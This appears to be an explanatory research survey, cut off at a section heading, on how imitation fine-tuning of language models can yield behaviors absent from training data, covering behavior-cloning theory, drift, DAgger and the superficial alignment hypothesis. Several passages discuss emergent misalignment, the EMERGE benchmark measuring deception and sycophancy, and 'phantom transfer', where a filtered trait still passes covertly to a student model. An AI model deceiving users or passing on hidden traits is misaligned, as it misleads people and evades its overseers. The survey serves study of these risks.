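# How imitation fine-tuning can produce behaviors absent from its training data

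## What supervised fine-tuning optimizes and when a behavior counts as absent

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a language model by training it to imitate example responses. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating the process. In pretraining, developers first train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions, since many documents follow one question with another. SFT usually comes next. It trains the model on demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt that a user might send with the response that the model should return. A person or another model may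 write the demonstrations. When a model writes them, researchers call it the teacher and the model being trained the student.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both train the model to predict the next token, but pretraining corpora often run to trillions of tokens, while later stages frequently rely on a few thousand curated examples (Daras, Papachristou et al., 2026, *Ambient LLMs*). These examples cover very little of what users will ask, so most of the prompts a fine-tuned model receives have no demonstration in the fine-tuning data. Researchers disagree about whether the model's behavior on those prompts is still imitation.

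### The loss and its minimum

For each demonstration, the training procedure looks up the probability that the model gave to each token of the response and adjusts the model's parameters to raise it. The penalty is the log loss, or cross-entropy. With $N$ demonstrations, prompts $x_i$, responses $y_i$ and parameters $\theta$, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t})$$

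where $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of response $i$ and $y_{i,<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. One with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

The loss usually excludes the prompt's tokens. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, for instance, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compute it only on the assistant's responses. SFT of this kind trains a model to respond to prompts but not to predict which prompts will arrive. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) writes the loss as an average over a fixed distribution of prompts.

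What would a model look like that had driven this loss as low as it can go? Suppose that on one prompt 70% of demonstrators answer "yes" and 30% answer "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 pays 0.76 on average. At 0.5 it pays 0.69, and at 0.7 it pays 0.61, which is the lowest attainable value. The same holds in general. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives an identity that, for the average over the whole population of demonstrations, amounts to

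$$L(\theta) = H(\pi^\star) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

Here $\pi^\star$ is the demonstrators' distribution over responses. Its entropy, $H(\pi^\star)$, measures how varied those responses are, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}$, measures how far the model's distribution is from the demonstrators'. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, a property that *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses to justify the choice of loss. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives the same responses as the demonstrators in the same proportions, including their mistakes and disagreements. The formula does not reward a model for picking the demonstrators' best answer.

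This result assumes unlimited data and a model able to represent the demonstrators. Real datasets mostly pair each prompt with a single response, and a model that exactly minimized the loss on such a dataset would have memorized it. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) partially checks how close actual models come to the ideal. If a model matches its data, the entropy of its predictions equals its log loss on those data. The paper reports that this equality broadly held for OLMo 2, a family of openly available models, at several sizes and both before and after SFT. The check is weak because a model can pass it on average while being wrong about particular contexts.

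### Tokens as actions

Roboticists had studied the same procedure for decades under the name of behavior cloning, in which a learner predicts a demonstrator's actions from the available observations. In the late 1980s, a system called ALVINN learned to steer a vehicle by mimicking human drivers. In the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) derives the log loss for a robot with a finite set of actions by looking for the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable. SFT has the same objective, with recorded tokens in place of actions.

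Foster, Block and Misra (2024) spell out the correspondence between behavior cloning and SFT in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, starting with the prompt, and the action is the next token. The only effect of an action is to append that token to the text. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) illustrate this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* with the prompt "The color of the sky". The action "is" changes the situation to "The color of the sky is", and the next action is "blue". The whole sequence is called a rollout. With these substitutions, the behavior-cloning objective becomes the next-token objective, so SFT is literally a case of behavior cloning.

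Because of this correspondence, theorems about cloned drivers and robots hold for language models wherever their assumptions do. The correspondence is especially direct for agents. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) fine-tune small models on a stronger model's recorded browsing sessions, where each click changes the page that comes next, much as steering changes the view of the road. An important difference is the starting point. Santana's recipe for behavior cloning initializes the network's parameters, for example at random, while SFT starts from a network that has already been trained on a large share of the written record and has its own behavioral tendencies.

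### What the loss leaves open

Every term in the loss comes from a context that occurs in the data, where a context is a prompt plus the part of the response already written. Daras and colleagues prove that, for any distribution over contexts, a student that minimizes the log loss on the teacher's next tokens in those contexts matches the teacher on every context the distribution can produce. The theorem puts no condition on the student in other contexts. To analyze finite datasets, they switch to a much simpler log-linear model, expressly to avoid arguing about how language models generalize to contexts they have not seen.

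A practitioner's guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), makes a similar point without the mathematics. A model that copies an expert's path does not learn what to do when the situation matches no example. It still produces probabilities for every context, so it will do something, and its pretraining, architecture and optimization details determine what it does.

An invented example shows how much room there is. A library wants an assistant to handle requests to renew loans. It collects 1,000 demonstrations from its staff. In 500 of them a member writes in English and the staff reply "Renewed". In the other 500 a visitor without a membership writes in French and the staff reply "Declined". Every message mentions whether the writer is a member, and the staff looked at nothing else. Two rules reproduce all 1,000 replies:

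1. Renew the loan if the writer is a member.
2. Renew the loan if the writer uses English.

Suppose that a model following either rule gives a probability of 0.99 to the reply that the rule selects. Its loss is about 0.01 per demonstration, and exactly the same under both rules. If a member then writes in French, a model that learned the membership rule renews the loan, while one that learned the language rule declines it. The second model turns members away because of the language they write in, which no librarian ever did, and its training loss does not show this.

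Even a million more demonstrations of the same two kinds would not break the tie. Adding one renewal for a French-speaking member would break it by a small margin. The language rule would have a loss of 4.6 on that example, raising its average loss over the 1,001 demonstrations from 0.010 to 0.015.

### Drift and prompt shift

A model can end up outside the contexts in its training data in two ways, and researchers' explanations for unwanted behavior do not all concern the same one.

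Drift occurs when a model's own earlier outputs change the situations it meets. In training, the text before each token comes from the demonstrator, whereas in use it comes from the model. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe a self-driving car approaching a yellow light. In the recorded drives, the previous action almost always predicts the current one, so the cloned driver learns to rely on it. When it brakes once by mistake, that action leads it to brake again, and the car diverges further and further from anything the human did. Ishmam and Marino describe the same hazard for web agents, whose training covers only the pages and histories that the teacher reached. Theorists disagree about how fast such errors must grow with the length of a rollout.

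Prompt shift is a difference between the prompts in training and the prompts in use. It does not depend on the model's outputs. One example is the member who writes to the library in French. Another is a question about politics put to a model fine-tuned only on computer code.

One-word answers help to distinguish drift from prompt shift. The model has written nothing before such an answer, so drift cannot explain a wrong one. When a model gets a familiar kind of prompt, starts well and goes wrong after several hundred tokens, prompt shift is not the cause. Both drift and prompt shift can affect a long answer to an unfamiliar prompt. To separate them, an experimenter could replace the opening of the model's answer with one that a demonstrator wrote and see whether the problem persists.

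Standard validation is poorly suited to catching either. Developers commonly measure the loss on demonstrations held back from training, which have the same kinds of prompts and demonstrator-written prefixes as the training data. Spencer and colleagues note that the error on held-back data often diverges dramatically from the learner's performance once it acts on its own.

### Four senses of "absent"

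A behavior may be absent because it was *never shown*, meaning no demonstration contains it in any context. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists several apparent cases from earlier work. Training on outdated names of birds led a model to respond as if it lived in the 19th century. Training on insecure code led to emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behavior after fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task. Whether such a behavior was never shown depends on how broadly one describes it. Insecure code contains no violent advice, but it does show an assistant giving users something that can hurt them, so the demonstrations did contain the behavior under a broader description.

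The behavior may also have been *filtered out although the teacher had it*. Ye and colleagues use a method of this kind, which they call phantom transfer. They instruct a teacher model to hold some trait, such as a liking for a particular thing, and have it write short answers to unrelated prompts. A keyword filter and a second model acting as judge then remove every answer that mentions or hints at the trait. If a student trained on the remaining answers still picks up the trait, researchers call this subliminal learning. Whether the trait is really absent from the data depends on how well the filter works, and the data still come from a model that had the trait.

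A behavior *shown only in another context* appears in the training data, but only with a different subject or setting. A model trained on bad medical advice is following its examples when it gives more bad medical advice, but if it also starts giving bad financial advice, it has extended the behavior to a new subject. Domingues and colleagues make this distinction in their definition of emergent misalignment, which requires both the prompt and the harmful content to lie outside the training domain.

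In the remaining sense, a behavior counts as absent if the demonstrators *showed it less often than the trained model does it*. Human drivers brake, for example, but a cloned driver may keep braking once it has begun, which its demonstrators did not do. A model that minimized the log loss would reproduce the demonstrators' rates in the contexts they covered, so an excess means either that training fell short of the minimum or that the model has moved into other contexts. Neither explanation requires a new kind of behavior, so this is the least dramatic of the four claims and probably the easiest to establish.

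### The comparisons that a claim of novelty needs

A fine-tuned model's outputs alone cannot support any of these claims, because the model may have behaved the same way before fine-tuning. The experimenter also needs to know how often the behavior occurred before training. Ye and colleagues count a dataset as producing a side effect only if the score after training exceeds the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the score before it. Domingues and colleagues compare each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, using identical prompts. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items for eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception and sycophancy.

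A rise over the earlier rate doesn't show what caused it, because fine-tuning on almost anything can disturb a model. Researchers therefore use a *matched control*, a second run on similar but harmless data. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 2% of its answers before training, 9% after training on flawed data, and 8% after training on the control data. Fine-tuning as such then accounts for about six percentage points of the rise, and the flaws for about one. In EMERGE, twelve of the thirteen harmful datasets have a control with the same prompts but sound responses, and both runs use the same settings and random seed. The control models showed almost no increase in misbehavior, which is good evidence that the responses in the harmful data caused the increase in the other models. However, Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so small differences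 between datasets could be due to chance.

Another check is *a test on the training task*. If a model trained on bad medical advice still gives sound medical advice, the training did not work, and the lack of wider effects is uninformative. The test also identifies what the examples taught directly. EMERGE sorts its items into 15 subject areas and drops those that match the training data, such as requests for malware when the data were insecure code. When a dataset directly targets one of the eight behaviors, the benchmark reports that behavior separately as a positive control. It also tracks general capability and coherence, since a judge may mistake false answers from a model damaged by fine-tuning for deception.

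### Five views

One view is that imitation reproduces its demonstrations if the model can represent the demonstrators' policy and has enough examples to learn it. Robotics researchers have long emphasized drift instead, in which small errors lead a model into situations where nobody showed it what to do. Researchers studying causal confusion focus on misleading cues, because a model can predict its demonstrators well from something that merely accompanies their actions, as the library's assistant did with language. Others focus on demonstrators who act on knowledge that the imitator lacks. Copying their confident answers can turn into guessing, and some researchers explain hallucination this way. The most recent view, from work on language models, is that narrow fine-tuning selects a persona, a consistent character that the pretrained model could already take on, whose other traits then appear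 on prompts far from the training data.

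## The view that imitation reproduces its demonstrations

The best argument that imitation is faithful is a theorem by Foster and colleagues. It shows that a model trained with the log loss closely matches its demonstrator over whole rollouts of any length, provided that it has enough demonstrations and can represent the demonstrator. Under earlier theory, the damage from errors could grow with the square of a rollout's length. The theorem applies when the model acts on its own outputs, so it guarantees much more than accurate next-token prediction on someone else's text.

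### From single tokens to whole rollouts

The proof starts from the probability that a policy produces a particular rollout, which is the product of the probabilities of the policy's actions and the environment's responses. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the log losses of the individual actions add up to minus the log probability of the whole rollout, apart from the environment's terms. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that these terms don't affect the minimization, because they are the same for every policy. For a language model they are zero, since the environment only appends each token to the text. Minimizing the loss token by token therefore selects the policy that makes the recorded rollouts, taken whole, most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation, and statisticians have long known how fast it converges.

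The theorem rests on an assumption called realizability. Let $\Pi$ be the policy class, the set of policies that the learner can choose from, and $|\Pi|$ their number. Foster and colleagues assume that $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator's policy $\pi^\star$, and for simplicity they take $\Pi$ to be finite. Given $n$ demonstrated rollouts, the policy $\hat\pi$ with the lowest log loss then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

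$$D_H^2(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the squared Hellinger distance between the model's and the demonstrator's distributions over rollouts. It is the sum, over all possible rollouts, of the squared difference between the square roots of the rollout's probabilities under the two policies. It equals 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no rollout in common. The rollout length $H$ does not appear on the right side.

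This limits how often a model can do something that was never shown. With 22,000 candidate policies, so that $\log|\Pi|$ is about 10, and 1,000 demonstrations, the bound at 99% confidence is 2 × 14.6 / 1,000, or about 0.029. A rollout that the demonstrator never produces has probability zero under $\pi^\star$, so it adds its full probability under the model to the distance. All such rollouts together can therefore make up at most 2.9% of what the model produces, or 0.3% with 10,000 demonstrations. Anyone who claims that pure imitators are safe from catastrophic aims needs a result of this kind.

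Imitation theorists usually measure failure by regret, the difference between the demonstrator's expected total reward and the model's. The reward is used only for scoring, and the learner never sees it. Let $R$ be the largest total reward a rollout can earn. For a deterministic demonstrator, who always takes the same action in the same situation, Foster and colleagues show that regret is at most $4R$ times the squared Hellinger distance. This bound is of order $R\log|\Pi|/n$, compared with $RH\log|\Pi|/n$ in the older analysis.

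For a task of 500 steps that awards a single point at the end, again with $\log|\Pi| = 10$ and 1,000 demonstrations, the new bound on regret is 1 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.01 points, ignoring constants. The older bound is 1 × 500 × 10 / 1,000 = 5 points, which is useless because regret cannot exceed one point. It would take 500,000 demonstrations to lower the older bound to 0.01. If the task instead awards a point at every step, $R$ is 500, so the new bound is 5 points and the older one is 2,500, out of a possible 500.

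The factor of 500 disappears because Foster and colleagues bound the probability of any disagreement in the entire rollout, here by about 1%. The older analysis bounded the model's average error rate per step, also by about 1%, and assumed that any error could ruin the rest of the rollout. With a 1% risk at each of 500 steps, a ruinous error is almost certain.

The data show how often the model would disagree with the demonstrator on the demonstrator's rollouts, but regret depends on disagreements on the model's own rollouts. Foster and colleagues prove that, for a deterministic demonstrator, the probability of at least one disagreement is the same in both cases, because the two take the same actions and meet the same situations until they first disagree. Drift can make matters much worse after the first mistake, but the bound already assumes the worst possible outcome from that point.

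A learner that minimizes the number of wrong actions instead of the log loss gets a similar guarantee if it chooses among deterministic policies and fits the data perfectly. If its fit is slightly off, the factor $H$ can return, whereas the guarantee for the log loss degrades only by the size of the optimization error.

Human demonstrators rarely answer the same question in the same words, so the case where the demonstrator's answers vary is more relevant to language models. The worst-case regret is then of order $R\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, or 0.1 instead of 0.01 in the example with a single point. It still does not depend on length when $R$ is fixed. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this in general, even if it keeps querying the demonstrator during training, as DAgger does.

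These numbers don't apply to an actual language model. Neural networks have infinitely many possible settings, so the theory replaces $\log|\Pi|$ with another measure of complexity. For a simple class of policies built on $d$ fixed features, the squared distance shrinks roughly as $d/n$. If every parameter of a large model counted as such a feature, $d$ would be in the billions and $n$ in the thousands, and the bound would be useless. The theorem does show that length alone need not cause imitation to fail, at least for models that, like transformers, use the same parameters at every step.

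### Longer tasks in practice

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by varying the length of several tasks. For each task, they recorded rollouts from an expert neural network and used them to train a second network, starting from random weights, to imitate it. The two networks had the same architecture, so the imitator could represent the expert. Foster and colleagues also scaled the rewards so that the expert earned at most one point on average, whatever the task's length.

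In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure has to walk to the right by moving its joints. The imitator's regret hardly changed as episodes grew from 50 to 500 steps. In Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, regret fell somewhat as episodes became longer. Foster and colleagues suspect this is because a longer recording contains more examples of what to do.

In a Walker2d training run with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps, the log loss on held-back demonstrations predicted the imitator's reward well, although Spencer and colleagues had found that held-back loss diverged from performance in use. The relationship was weaker when the researchers trained with squared error, and some policies with nearly the same held-back error earned quite different rewards. Held-back loss, the usual validation test, can therefore predict performance under favorable conditions, which here included an imitator with the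 same architecture as the expert.

The results for text were less clear. A small transformer received a string of opening and closing brackets of three kinds and had to close all the open ones in the right order. With the number of demonstrations fixed, regret rose with the number of symbols required. Foster and colleagues argue that this is consistent with the theorem, because longer strings call for a more complex policy, so $\log|\Pi|$ grows. They report that a measure of the size of the expert's weights also grew with length, while in a simple driving game both that measure and the regret rose only a little. The explanation is plausible, but the size of the weights is a rough proxy for complexity. Length also did the most harm in the task most like SFT, which is a difficulty for the view that imitation reproduces its demonstrations.

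### New prompts and policies out of reach

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates the guarantee for language models. It explicitly assumes that prompts come from the same fixed distribution in training and in use, and it averages the Hellinger distance over that distribution. The theorem therefore limits the effects of drift but does not address prompt shift. In the library example, the assistant's two rules differ only on prompts outside the distribution, so the distance between them is zero, and a model that turns away every French-speaking member would count as a perfect imitator.

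Realizability can also fail, and then a model may do something nobody demonstrated, even in situations the demonstrations cover. Suppose that when drivers approach an obstacle in the middle of the road, half of them steer 20 degrees to the left and half steer 20 degrees to the right. A model is trained on recordings of them to output a single steering angle with the lowest average squared error. If it always picks the same side, its squared error is zero for half the drivers and 40² = 1,600 for the other half, an average of 800. If it steers straight ahead, it is off by 20 degrees every time, and the average is 400. No other single angle has a lower average, so the model that best imitates the drivers under these constraints steers into the obstacle.

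*RoCUS* (2020) describes the same failure in a robot simulator and warns that squared error would drive the prediction to the average of left and right, causing a head-on collision. The average is bad because a path on the left of an obstacle cannot be gradually deformed into one on the right without crossing the obstacle, as Lee, Lee and Yoon (2026) explain in *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control*. Their network avoids the problem by predicting a side for each obstacle, and a conventional optimizer then computes the steering.

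A model trained with the log loss can still average its demonstrations if it can represent only a single bell curve of fixed width, because the log loss is then equivalent to squared error. Such a curve cannot have one peak on the left and another on the right. A model with separate probabilities for "left", "straight" and "right" would learn to pass on each side half the time. Language models likewise assign a probability to every token, so they don't have to average two words into a third.

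Even in robotics, it is unclear how often averaging causes trouble. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) reports that standard simulated benchmarks contain few situations with several distinct good actions, and that models predicting a single action remain competitive on them. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared single-action models with generative ones, which can represent several peaks, on 28 benchmarks. They attribute the generative models' advantage mainly to the noise added in training and to computing each action in several supervised steps. Continuous actions also cause a problem that tokens do not. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), earlier work showed that a model trained on continuous actions with the log loss cannot reliably imitate a deterministic expert.

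Language models can still fall short of their demonstrators in subtler ways, as when a small model imitates a much stronger one. Rohatgi and colleagues show that response length then matters again. In their worst cases, some policy in the class is within a squared Hellinger distance of $\varepsilon^2$ of the demonstrator, yet minimizing the log loss selects one whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the number of tokens in a response. If the best available policy has a squared distance of 0.001 and a response has 500 tokens, the trained model may end up at about 0.5, constants aside. They prove that every training objective that sums a loss over tokens has this weakness in the worst case, and the method that avoids it is computationally impractical. The harm depends on the kind of misfit as well as its size, since Foster and colleagues had found a milder result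 for models whose misfit is small by a stricter measure.

### Does fine-tuning mainly set the style?

The theorem does not determine how a model behaves on new prompts. Some researchers have tried to fill this gap by arguing that SFT changes very little. If it only teaches a style of response, a model given an unfamiliar prompt should draw on what it learned in pretraining and present it in the style of the demonstrations. Fine-tuning would therefore be unlikely to create new behaviors.

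In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this idea its best-known form, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which formats to use with users. To test this, they fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations. They took 750 from online forums and similar sites and wrote or edited the rest for variety and a uniform tone. Human raters judged the model's answers at least as good as those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases. The raters also tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

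The tests on unfamiliar requests are more relevant here. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 prompts whose format did not closely resemble anything in the training data. They rated 45% of the answers excellent and 20% failures, compared with 50% and 12% in their main sample of 50 prompts. The model could also hold a coherent conversation over several turns, although the training set contained no conversations. These samples are small, but they suggest that the model applied the style of its examples to new kinds of request with little loss of quality.

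Later work has supported the claim about style and weakened the rest. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned models on growing numbers of examples and sorted their mistakes by type. Formatting errors largely stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning continued to improve. They also compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, one trained on the LIMA data and one on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the LIMA version solved 14.7% and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA version's answers in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics version's in 0.24%. Wrong answers can thus be rated highly because they sound like an assistant's, which casts some doubt on the evidence for the original hypothesis.

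*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that success with a few examples shows only that superficial methods work to some degree. It tested for superficiality by retraining only a model's output layer, which was not enough for reasoning tasks.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) reply to these critics in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* with a more precise version of the hypothesis. They measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, given access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of additional weights. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised the pretrained model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, whereas none of the pretrained models they tested had solved more than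 29.6% unaided. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. Under this version of the hypothesis, a little information is often enough for high performance, but the best possible performance may require far more.

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) similarly finds that, for a one-billion-parameter model, minimal SFT is enough to teach the form of an answer and that reasoning improves during the reinforcement learning that follows.

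The revised hypothesis is well supported, but it gives less reason than the original to expect faithful imitation. If a few hundred bytes can more than double a model's score in mathematics, then a small dataset can have large effects, and some of them may be unintended. Vergara-Browne and colleagues score each program only on its target task, so their measure would not detect side effects.

### Imitators that outperform their demonstrators

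Some departures from the demonstrations are improvements. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next move in records of online chess games. They used only games by players below a certain rating, and the models were not given the board or the rules. A model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1500, and so did one trained on players rated up to 1300. Both results required sampling at a low *temperature*, which concentrates a model's probability on the moves that were already most likely.

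Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealized setting, plain imitation cannot outperform the best demonstrator. A model that minimizes log loss on data from several players plays each move as often as they do on average. If one player plays the best move 40% of the time and another 50%, the model plays it 45% of the time.

Lowering the temperature changes this because it works like a majority vote. Suppose that in some position 40% of players choose the best move and the rest split among three different blunders, at 20% each. At a temperature of 1, the model reproduces these proportions and blunders 60% of the time. At a temperature of 0.25, which raises each probability to the fourth power and rescales the results, it plays the best move 84% of the time, and this share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. This works because the players' mistakes are spread across several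 moves, so no single blunder is as common as the best move.

The gains in the chess experiment came largely from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from ordinary sampling to near zero raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weaker players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake. Variety among the players also seems to matter. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and its training games showed less variety of moves in common positions.

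The same mechanism can make a model worse. If 60% of players fall for the same trap, a model sampled at a temperature near zero will make that mistake every time, even though training reproduced the players' proportions accurately. The sampling method causes the increase. Foster and colleagues' theorem applies to a model that samples from the distribution it has learned, so a developer who lowers the temperature loses part of the theorem's guarantee.

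In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the work to facts, using a network of invented people and places so that the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of the facts and made errors independently of the others. At a temperature of zero the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, while at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. Models could also outperform experts who shared the same misconceptions, as long as each expert wrote mostly about subjects they knew.

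In their last experiment, which goes beyond canceling out mistakes, Abreu and colleagues asked a larger model questions that required combining two facts, such as where a certain person's employer is based, when no single expert knew both. The model answered 34% correctly, and more than 60% when it first wrote out the intermediate step. A simple guessing strategy scored 20%. The demonstrations included the separate facts but never these correct answers. The chess results involve no such novelty. Zhang and colleagues caution that those results are not evidence of new abstract reasoning, because the model played well by choosing the moves its demonstrators already favored, more consistently than any of them did.

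## The view that small errors lead the model away from what was demonstrated

Any imitator trained on a limited number of demonstrations will sometimes depart from its demonstrator. The log-loss guarantee limits how often this happens but assumes the worst possible outcome after an error. Robotics researchers have focused on what happens after an error. In their view, one error makes the next more likely, until the learner behaves in ways that nobody showed it.

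### A driver who never has to recover

ALVINN, an early driving network trained by imitation, already had this problem. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a tiny version with five hidden units that took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and chose a steering direction. It learned in about five minutes from a person driving a van at 4 miles per hour. The person kept the van in the middle of the road, so the network had no examples of steering back from a bad position. A more skillful driver would have made this worse by straying from the middle even less.

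Pomerleau generated the missing examples artificially. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to create 14 more, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 meters to one side or turned by up to six degrees. A simple steering model then calculated the direction that would bring the van back to the point the person had been heading for. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* presents a simpler version that shifts each image seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 25 centimeters. With these additions, the network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road that were not in its training data.

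Neither paper compares this network with one trained without the extra images, so the case for drift relies on Pomerleau's reasoning about what the data lacked. The remedy also depends on using geometry to calculate, from the camera's position, how to return to the middle of the road. There is no similar formula for correcting an essay that has drifted.

### The quadratic bound

Twenty years later, Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage such errors can do. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error rate, the probability that it picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations that the demonstrator meets. If $J$ stands for expected total cost, then

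$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^\star) + \varepsilon T^2$$

For a deterministic demonstrator, the reasoning again starts from the first disagreement, before which the two meet the same situations. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, the learner's error rate at that step on the demonstrator's situations. From then on the learner can lose at most 1 per step, or $T-t+1$ in total. The expected extra cost is at most

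$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; \varepsilon T^2$$

because the $\varepsilon_t$ average to $\varepsilon$. One factor of $T$ counts the opportunities to go wrong, and the other counts the steps that a single error can spoil.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 100, which is uninformative because the learner cannot lose more than 100 steps. If the learner has a 1% chance of error at every step, independently of the steps before, it completes the task without an error with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If the first error ruins every step from that point on, the learner loses 37 steps on average (the two 37s are a coincidence). If each error affected only its own step, it would lose one on average. The quadratic growth is clearer at a lower error rate. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the average loss under the first assumption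 is 4.9 steps on a task of 100 steps and 18.8 on a task of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

Real tasks can be this bad. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Suppose the learner should keep repeating one of two symbols but gets this wrong 1% of the time. After an error, it copies its own wrong symbol until another error switches it back. Over 100 steps it makes about 29 errors, compared with about one in a test that always supplies the correct previous symbol.

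This is consistent with the log-loss guarantee, which concerns how rare errors become with enough data, while Ross and Bagnell take the error rate as given and ask how much harm it can do. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) adds that $T$ is best understood as the length of time over which one mistake can still matter. A driver who strays by a few centimeters and corrects it within a second has a short effective horizon, even on a long road.

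### Letting the learner make mistakes in training

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), that collects demonstrations in the situations the learner gets itself into. It works as follows:

1. Record the demonstrator performing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the current policy perform the task and save every situation it reaches.
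3. Ask the demonstrator which action they would take in each of those situations. The learner records these answers but does not carry them out.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In the early rounds, the demonstrator can take some of the actions so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better policy would never reach.

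They tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person supplied the demonstrations. Plain behavior cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. Bagnell reports three or four failures per lap. He also rules out the usual explanations, since the model was rich enough for the task and its error on held-out data was close to its training error. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 examples in each, the kart never fell off.

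The other game, Super Mario Bros., provided a clear example of behavior that was never demonstrated. The demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because it had no example of how to get free. DAgger's policies reached the same spots during training, received the correct actions and learned to get unstuck.

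DAgger's theoretical advantage depends on whether mistakes can be undone. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. For a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ on the situations it reaches itself, Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. If a demonstrator could repair any mistake within three steps, $u$ would be about 3, and the extra cost with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$ would be at most 3. If a mistake sends a car off a cliff, advice on how to recover is useless, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound returns to 100. Even when recovery is possible, DAgger's error rate can't be assumed to match that of a policy trained only on the original demonstrations, because DAgger must also learn to predict the right action after its own mistakes, which makes the prediction problem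 harder.

The experiment closest to text in the DAgger paper involved reading handwritten words one letter at a time. A model that ignored neighboring letters got 82% of letters right. Adding the previous letter as an input, with the correct letter always supplied during training, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. Drift did little harm here, probably because the model's own output was only a small part of its input compared with the image of the letter. In a language model's long answer, by contrast, nearly all the recent text is the model's own.

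### Why small errors can grow faster in continuous control

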